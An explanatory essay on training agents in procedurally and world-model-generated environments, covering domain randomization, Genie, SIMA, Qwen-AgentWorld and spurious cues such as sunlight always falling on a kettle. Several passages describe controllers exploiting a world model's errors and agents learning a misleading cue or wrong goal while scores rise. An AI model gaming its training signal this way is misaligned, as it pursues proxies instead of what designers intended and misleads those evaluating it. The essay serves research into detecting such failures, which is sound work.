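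The familiarity score does not require anyone to specify what makes a real image unusual. Strange lighting, an unfamiliar table or a scratch on the lens could all lower it. But the score can miss a misleading cue. In the customer's flat, the sink and the window may each look familiar, and only their relative positions are new. A network that has learned to look for windows and ignore sinks may respond to the flat exactly as it did to the training kitchens. The familiarity score would then be high because the network ignores the feature that matters.

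Designers can also use real data to correct the randomization ranges, as OpenAI's researchers did by hand before ADR. *AgentRobustBench* mentions methods that do this automatically by updating the distribution from real trials during training. One way is to record what the robot did, replay the same commands in many simulated worlds and shift the ranges towards the worlds that best match the recording. This can correct only parameters already on the list, but if even the best match is poor, the designers learn that the simulator is probably missing something, as it was with the tendons.

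The company could also try its robot in real flats. If one flat in five has a window away from the sink, ten flats chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one such flat. If only one flat in a hundred does, the chance falls to about 10%, and the company would need about 300 flats for a 95% chance. Someone watching the robot would notice cups piling up on a desk, even if they had never suspected that the window mattered. Working out why would take longer, because the flat would also differ from the training kitchens in many other ways.

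## Randomization when a learned model generates the world

The household robot company could also generate its kitchens with a world model instead of a template. A world model is a neural network that has learned, mostly from recordings, to predict what an environment does next. An agent trains inside it much as it would in an ordinary simulator. The agent chooses an action, and the model generates the agent's next observation. The model places features such as windows wherever its training data make them likely.

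Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, describe the difference with two formulas. In a hand-built generator, a program *g* turns a set of parameters *z* into an environment *E*:

*E* = *g*(*z*), with *z* ~ *p*(*z*).

Designers can list the parameters, rebuild the same environment exactly, or change one parameter and leave the rest alone. A world model instead draws the environment from a distribution that depends on a prompt *u*:

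*E* ~ *p*<sub>φ</sub>(*E* | *u*),

where φ stands for the network's weights. The prompt may fix a few features, such as a red kettle, and the model fills in all the others. According to Zhang and colleagues, programs are easier to control and check, while world models offer broader coverage. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, chose a hand-built simulator for their generated homes because prompting a system such as Google DeepMind's Genie gives too little control over the details of a scene.

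### Genie, SIMA and simulated tools

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a source of unlimited training environments for agents. It turned a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent could explore with keyboard and mouse commands. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe a successor that works from a text prompt and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. It generates each frame from the description, the user's actions and the earlier frames, without keeping an explicit 3D map of the world. Earlier frames can influence new ones for up to about a minute.

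*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on October 27, 2026, with sound and more advanced physics. Google opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can supply text and reference images, and can change the weather or add characters while the world is running. A session lasts a few minutes, and details may drift.

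Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to act in 3D virtual worlds. SIMA 2 can navigate worlds that Genie has just generated. When the agent practises in a new environment, one Gemini model proposes tasks and a separate model scores its attempts. Google DeepMind's product page for *Genie 4* lists creating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as one future application, but gives no training results.

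Such results do exist for language world models, which generate text instead of images. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, presents a model that predicts what a computer terminal, search engine or other software tool would return after an agent's action. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions. The team used it to simulate 4,000 environments for an office-assistant agent, varying the user's request and details such as the computer's files and accounts. Training in these environments raised the agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. The simulator's quality mattered, since training with a general-purpose language model as the simulator gave scores of only 66.7 and 47.8.

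Designers can vary a generated world in several ways, and each leaves something unchanged.

| What designers vary | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Red kettle" or "blue kettle" | How the model fills in the rest |
| Starting image or state | A photograph of a different kitchen | How the model continues from it |
| Sampling noise | The same prompt with new random numbers | The distribution for that prompt |
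| Weights | Some of the network's units switched off | The recordings the model learned from |
| Choice of generated worlds | More of the worlds that teach the agent most | The set of worlds to choose from |

### Varying the weights

Domain randomization varies parameters such as friction, but a neural network has no parameters labelled this way. *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) instead uses dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units.

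The experiments used two simple video games and treated each as the "real" environment. The data for the racing game came from 5,000 drives, in which an expert policy chose 90% of the actions and the rest were random. One network learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list, the reward and whether the episode would end. A small controller then trained entirely in the environment simulated by these predictions.

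While the second network was learning, dropout switched off each input or hidden unit with a probability of 5%. Dropout is usually turned off once a network is trained, but Wellmer and Kwok kept it on while the controller trained, raised the rate to 10%, and chose a new set of units at every step. Each set gives slightly different predictions, so the controller trained in a world whose rules kept changing slightly. One round of training could include more than a million versions of that world.

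The table gives average scores over 100 drives in the real racing game. For comparison, an expert trained directly in the game scored 885 and random actions scored −53.

| World in which the controller trained | Score in the real game |
|---|---|
| One world model, no dropout | 388 |
| One world model, with a little noise in the compressed images | 442 |
| Dropout only while the world model learned | −36 |
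| Dropout also while the controller trained | 610 |
| Two world models, one picked for each episode | 402 |
| Two world models, one picked at every step | −77 |

The gap between 388 and 610 is about seven times its standard error. But those 100 drives tested one trained controller per method, so they do not measure how much the result would change if Wellmer and Kwok repeated the training. In the other game, where the player dodges fireballs, the improvement was smaller, from 849 to 933.

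Dropout made the world model's predictions worse, so better accuracy cannot explain the gain. Wellmer and Kwok believe that a controller trained in a single world model learns to exploit the model's errors, and that this is harder when the errors keep changing. Dropout also had to be on while the world model learned. Otherwise, switching off units later changed the task so much that the controller scored about as badly as random actions.

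That preparation also limits which correlations dropout can break, because it trains the network to predict the same recordings whichever units are off. If a correlation appears in every recording, all versions of the network have learned to reproduce it. Dropout should therefore vary the errors that differ between versions, but is unlikely to remove a cue that was present throughout the data. This is an inference from how the method works, since Wellmer and Kwok did not test it.

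### Choosing among imagined levels

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, varied which imagined episodes the agent trained on and left the world model's weights alone. They recorded a million steps in 200 levels of each of seven games, including CoinRun. The recordings came from expert players, half-trained players and random play.

Güzel and colleagues' world model predicts the next image from the last four images and actions. It is a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in five passes. Separate networks predict the reward and the end of the episode. The researchers trained all these networks for about 10 hours on one graphics card and then froze them. After that, the agent trained only on play generated by the frozen networks.

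A "level" in this system consists of a recorded frame to start from and a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. Half of the time, the program picks both at random. Otherwise it replays a stored level, favouring those with a high score. The score is based on the agent's prediction errors, δ, which are positive when things turn out better than the agent expected:

score = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*≥*t*</sub> (γλ)<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> max(0, δ<sub>*k*</sub>).

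Here *T* is the length of the episode, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that give less weight to errors further in the future. Levels with many outcomes better than the agent predicted therefore come up more often.

Güzel and colleagues tested the agents in real levels that were not among the 200. They regard the method in the middle column of the table, which picks starting frames and lengths at random, as domain randomization. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

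| Game | Best method without a world model | Random imagined levels | Selected imagined levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Training on randomly chosen imagined levels was hardly better than learning from the recordings without a world model. Selecting the levels instead of choosing them at random improved performance by 16% to 41%. Late in training on CoinRun, the program also began to choose longer episodes more often, although it was given no information that these were harder.

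The experiment shows that agents can learn skills in imagined levels that carry over to new real ones, but not which goal they learned. In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of both recorded and test levels, so an agent that had learned only to run right would do as well as one that had learned to get the coin. The network that predicts rewards has the same problem, because its training data never include the end of a level without a coin or a coin anywhere else. It might predict a reward for reaching the end wall, and the agent would then be learning from the wrong reward.

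The selection rule could also miss useful evidence. If the agent expects a reward at the end wall and gets none, the error is negative, so the formula counts it as zero. Unlike Mead and colleagues' estimate, the rule would respond to an unexpected coin but not to the absence of an expected one. Like minimax regret, it can select only from the worlds available to it.

### A kettle that is always in the light

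Suppose the company now wants its robot to fetch a kettle, and uses a world model to generate the training kitchens. Each kitchen has two counters, with the kettle on one of them. The designers worry that the robot will learn to look for a particular colour, so a program picks the kettle's colour at random and writes it into the world model's prompt. The world model decides everything else, including the lighting. In every kitchen it generates, a patch of sunlight falls on the counter with the kettle.

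This could happen because photographers and film-makers usually light their subject, and mentioning a kettle in a prompt makes it the subject. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 asks for a watermelon in the centre of a stone plinth, in bright sunlight and against a soft-focus background. A model trained on many pictures composed this way may reproduce the arrangement even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. It is unknown whether Genie 4 does this for kettles.

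Let *c* be the kettle's colour, *s* the counter it stands on (left or right), and *w* everything the model fills in. The program draws *c* separately from *s*, so the colour alone does not reveal where the kettle is. But the robot observes *w* as well, and the model draws *w* from *p*<sub>φ</sub>(*w* | *c*, *s*), which may depend on the counter. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the kettle is on the left:

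*p*(left | *c*, *w*) / *p*(right | *c*, *w*) = *p*<sub>φ</sub>(*w* | *c*, left) / *p*<sub>φ</sub>(*w* | *c*, right).

The surroundings are uninformative only if the right-hand side equals 1 for every *w*, meaning that the model would have been equally likely to generate them with the kettle on the other counter. This holds for the light in a hand-built simulator that samples its position separately from the kettle's, but not in the generated kitchens. If the light fell on the kettle's counter in 95% of kitchens, sunlight on the left would make the odds 19 to 1 that the kettle is on the left, and if it always does, the odds are infinite.

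Randomizing the prompt can therefore break correlations among the features the prompt specifies, but not those between the goal and the features the model fills in. Generating more kitchens or drawing new sampling noise does not help, because every sample comes from the same conditional distribution. A robot that goes to the sunlit counter succeeds in training, but it will often fail in customers' homes if *p*<sub>φ</sub> reflects how people photograph kettles and not where they keep them.

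### Moving the kettle can move the light

In an ordinary simulator, designers can deal with unknown cues by finishing the room before choosing the goal's position at random. With a world model, the natural way to move a goal such as a kettle is to write "on the left counter" or "on the right counter" in the prompt. Designers then choose the position at random before the room exists, and the model generates surroundings to suit it, so the lighting changes with the kettle's position.

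The table assumes that the robot recognizes the kettle correctly 90% of the time, and that light and kettle are unrelated in customers' homes.

| How the training kitchens are made | Light is on the kettle's counter | Ideal learner follows | Success in training | Success in homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, with the light placed separately | 50% | kettle | 90% | 90% |
| Generated, with random colours in the prompt | 100% | light | 100% | 50% |
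| Generated, with random colours and counters in the prompt | 100% | light | 100% | 50% |
| Generated without a kettle, which a program then adds to a random counter | 50% | kettle | 90% | 90% |

The last row restores the original order, but it requires a world that a program can edit without regenerating the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a suitable hybrid, in which ordinary code fixes the environment's rules and a language model supplies content, such as the text of web pages. The model has to generate this content before the goal is placed, or at least without receiving the goal's position. Yeo and colleagues' simulated homes can also be edited this way. A language model picks an object and proposes a shift and a rotation, and a program moves the object step by step until it reaches the proposed position or would hit something. They have not yet trained an agent on the edited homes.

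Designers could also try to edit a generated world while it is running. They might ask Genie for a kitchen without a kettle, then request one on a randomly chosen counter. Frames generated before the request cannot depend on the random choice, but every later frame can, because the model generates it from both the request and the earlier frames. The model's tendency to match earlier frames may keep the light where it was, but Google DeepMind warns that details can shift, especially after several complex edits.

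A third option is to leave the generated world unchanged and randomize the instruction. If a generated kitchen contains a kettle, a toaster and a pan, the program can then randomly pick which one the robot must fetch. Sunlight may still fall on the kettle more often than on the other objects, but the kettle is now the target only a third of the time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter did something similar when they tested a version of SIMA in Genie 3, giving it several different goals in each world. Randomizing the instruction works only if the agent takes instructions and the generator doesn't receive them.

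Leaks are also harder to find in a world model than in an ordinary simulator, where designers can build the same room twice with the goal in different places and compare the images. In a world model, changing one word of the prompt can change how the same random numbers turn into an image, so two kitchens may differ everywhere for reasons unrelated to the kettle. Designers would have to look for a pattern across many kitchens. They could black out both counters in every image and train a classifier to guess from the rest which counter holds the kettle. If it did clearly better than 50% on new kitchens, the surroundings would contain a cue to the kettle's location, even if nobody could identify it. A score near 50% would be weaker evidence that there is no leak, because the classifier might have missed a cue that the robot could find. The classifier would also miss any cue inside the blacked-out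 areas, such as sunlight that falls only on the counter.

### Generators that receive the goal

Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3 has no information about SIMA's goal and simulates the future only from the agent's actions. An experiment on the Genie 4 page works differently. A Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Each frame then comes from

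*p*<sub>φ</sub>(next frame | earlier frames, actions, plan).

The plan names the object that matters. The model could draw that object more prominently than the others, or show a step succeeding when the robot's movements should have made it fail. Google DeepMind describes the experiment as early exploration and doesn't report either effect.

The Qwen team gave its simulator even more information. For one set of tool-using tasks, the simulator's instructions contained a summary of the hidden state (such as the contents of a database), the errors to introduce, and the final state that counted as success. The team compared agents trained with the simulator when it had these instructions and when it didn't, using two benchmarks that use real tools.

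| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None in simulation | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without the instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with the instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The instructions made simulated training much more useful, perhaps because the simulator's replies became more accurate. But the instructions could also leak information to the agent. If they identify the right file, the simulator might describe that file in more detail than the others, and the agent could learn to open whichever file has the longest description.

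The Qwen team raises this concern and argues that tests with real tools eliminate it. Those tests show that the agents learned something that works outside the simulator, but they don't rule out that the agents also learned shortcuts. An agent can become more skilled and pick up a misleading cue during the same training, and its overall score would still rise if the skill helped more often than the cue hurt.

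In some systems, a world model also supplies the reward. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang et al., 2025) trains robot policies with two world models. The first takes the starting image and a written instruction, and generates frames of the task being carried out. The frame in which it predicts that the task is complete becomes the goal image. The policy then acts in the second model and earns reward as its view becomes more like the goal image, with a bonus when the second model predicts completion. The paper reports that policies trained this way did 37.5% better on average than the alternatives in unfamiliar settings. But the reward depends on comparing whole images, so lighting and background can affect it along with the object. The robot could then be rewarded partly for matching an incidental feature, and randomizing that feature's link to the goal would no longer be enough.

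### A habit learned from a simulated search engine

Wellmer and Kwok, Güzel and colleagues, and the Qwen team all measured how well agents performed outside the generated world. None of them tested whether a cue that the generator added unprompted changed an agent's goal. The kettle example is an inference from how conditional generation works and from experiments on cues in ordinary simulators and datasets.

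The closest measurement comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, and it concerns a feature the team introduced on purpose. They trained one agent with a live search engine and another with a simulated one. The simulated engine served about a thousand invented worlds, each with its own database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, so the agent could not answer from memory. The team also instructed the simulator to keep complete answers out of the search result previews, so the agent had to open the full page to get an answer.

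At the start, both agents opened about 2.5 pages per task. After 60 training steps, the agent with the live engine opened about 1.5, because real previews often contained what it needed. The agent with the simulated engine opened about 4. Both had cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per task, so the second agent had not simply become more active. The second agent also scored higher on a benchmark of real web searches, 50.3% compared with 45.6%.

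A regular feature of a generated world can therefore shape an agent's habits. This case differs from one where a hidden cue changes an agent's goal, because here the habit helped, the designers had chosen the feature, and both agents were still trying to answer the question.

Researchers could test this directly by training robots in generated kitchens without controlling the light, then testing them in hand-built kitchens where the light and the kettle are on different counters. A second group, trained in kitchens where the light's position is independent of the kettle's, would show how many of the errors have other causes. To find out whether such cues arise without being planted, the researchers would have to leave the generator's usual patterns unchanged.

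### Variety that nobody had to list

A world model may still be the better choice, because it varies features that designers would not have thought to list. The company's template put a window over every sink, but a world model trained on many real kitchens will sometimes put the window elsewhere.

Generated kitchens may vary enough to keep a robot from relying on a window to find the sink. Suppose they have a window over the sink 80% of the time, and the robot recognizes a sink correctly 90% of the time. An ideal learner then follows the sink, because it is the more reliable guide. If the model exaggerated the usual arrangement and put the window there 95% of the time, the learner would follow the window instead. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how faithfully the generator reproduces the less common cases, and a collection of realistic-looking kitchens may still contain too few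 of them.

Designers could also train the robot in worlds from several generators. Suppose one generator always puts the light on the kettle's counter and another places the light without regard to the kettle. If each supplies half the kitchens, the light is on the kettle's counter 75% of the time, and a robot that recognizes the kettle 90% of the time does better by looking for the kettle than by following the light. Both generators can have flaws, as long as their flaws differ.

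The first difficulty is that generators from different companies may have learned from similar photographs and videos, in which case they would share the tendency to light the subject. The second is that if their images differ in style, the robot can learn to follow the light in one generator's kitchens and the kettle in the other's. It would then score 95% in training, compared with 90% for following the kettle everywhere, and its behavior in a real kitchen would depend on which generator's style the kitchen resembled.

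Wellmer and Kwok's experiment with two world models is weak evidence on this question. Both networks learned from the same recordings, so they probably learned the same correlations. Wellmer and Kwok also attribute the poor results to the controller having to use both networks' memories of the episode, which each network stores in its own form. An agent that receives only images would not have that problem.

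A second generator is also useful for testing. If a robot trained in one generator's kitchens does much worse in another's, it depends on something the two generators do not share. The designers can discover this even if they never thought of the light, but they would not notice a cue common to both generators.
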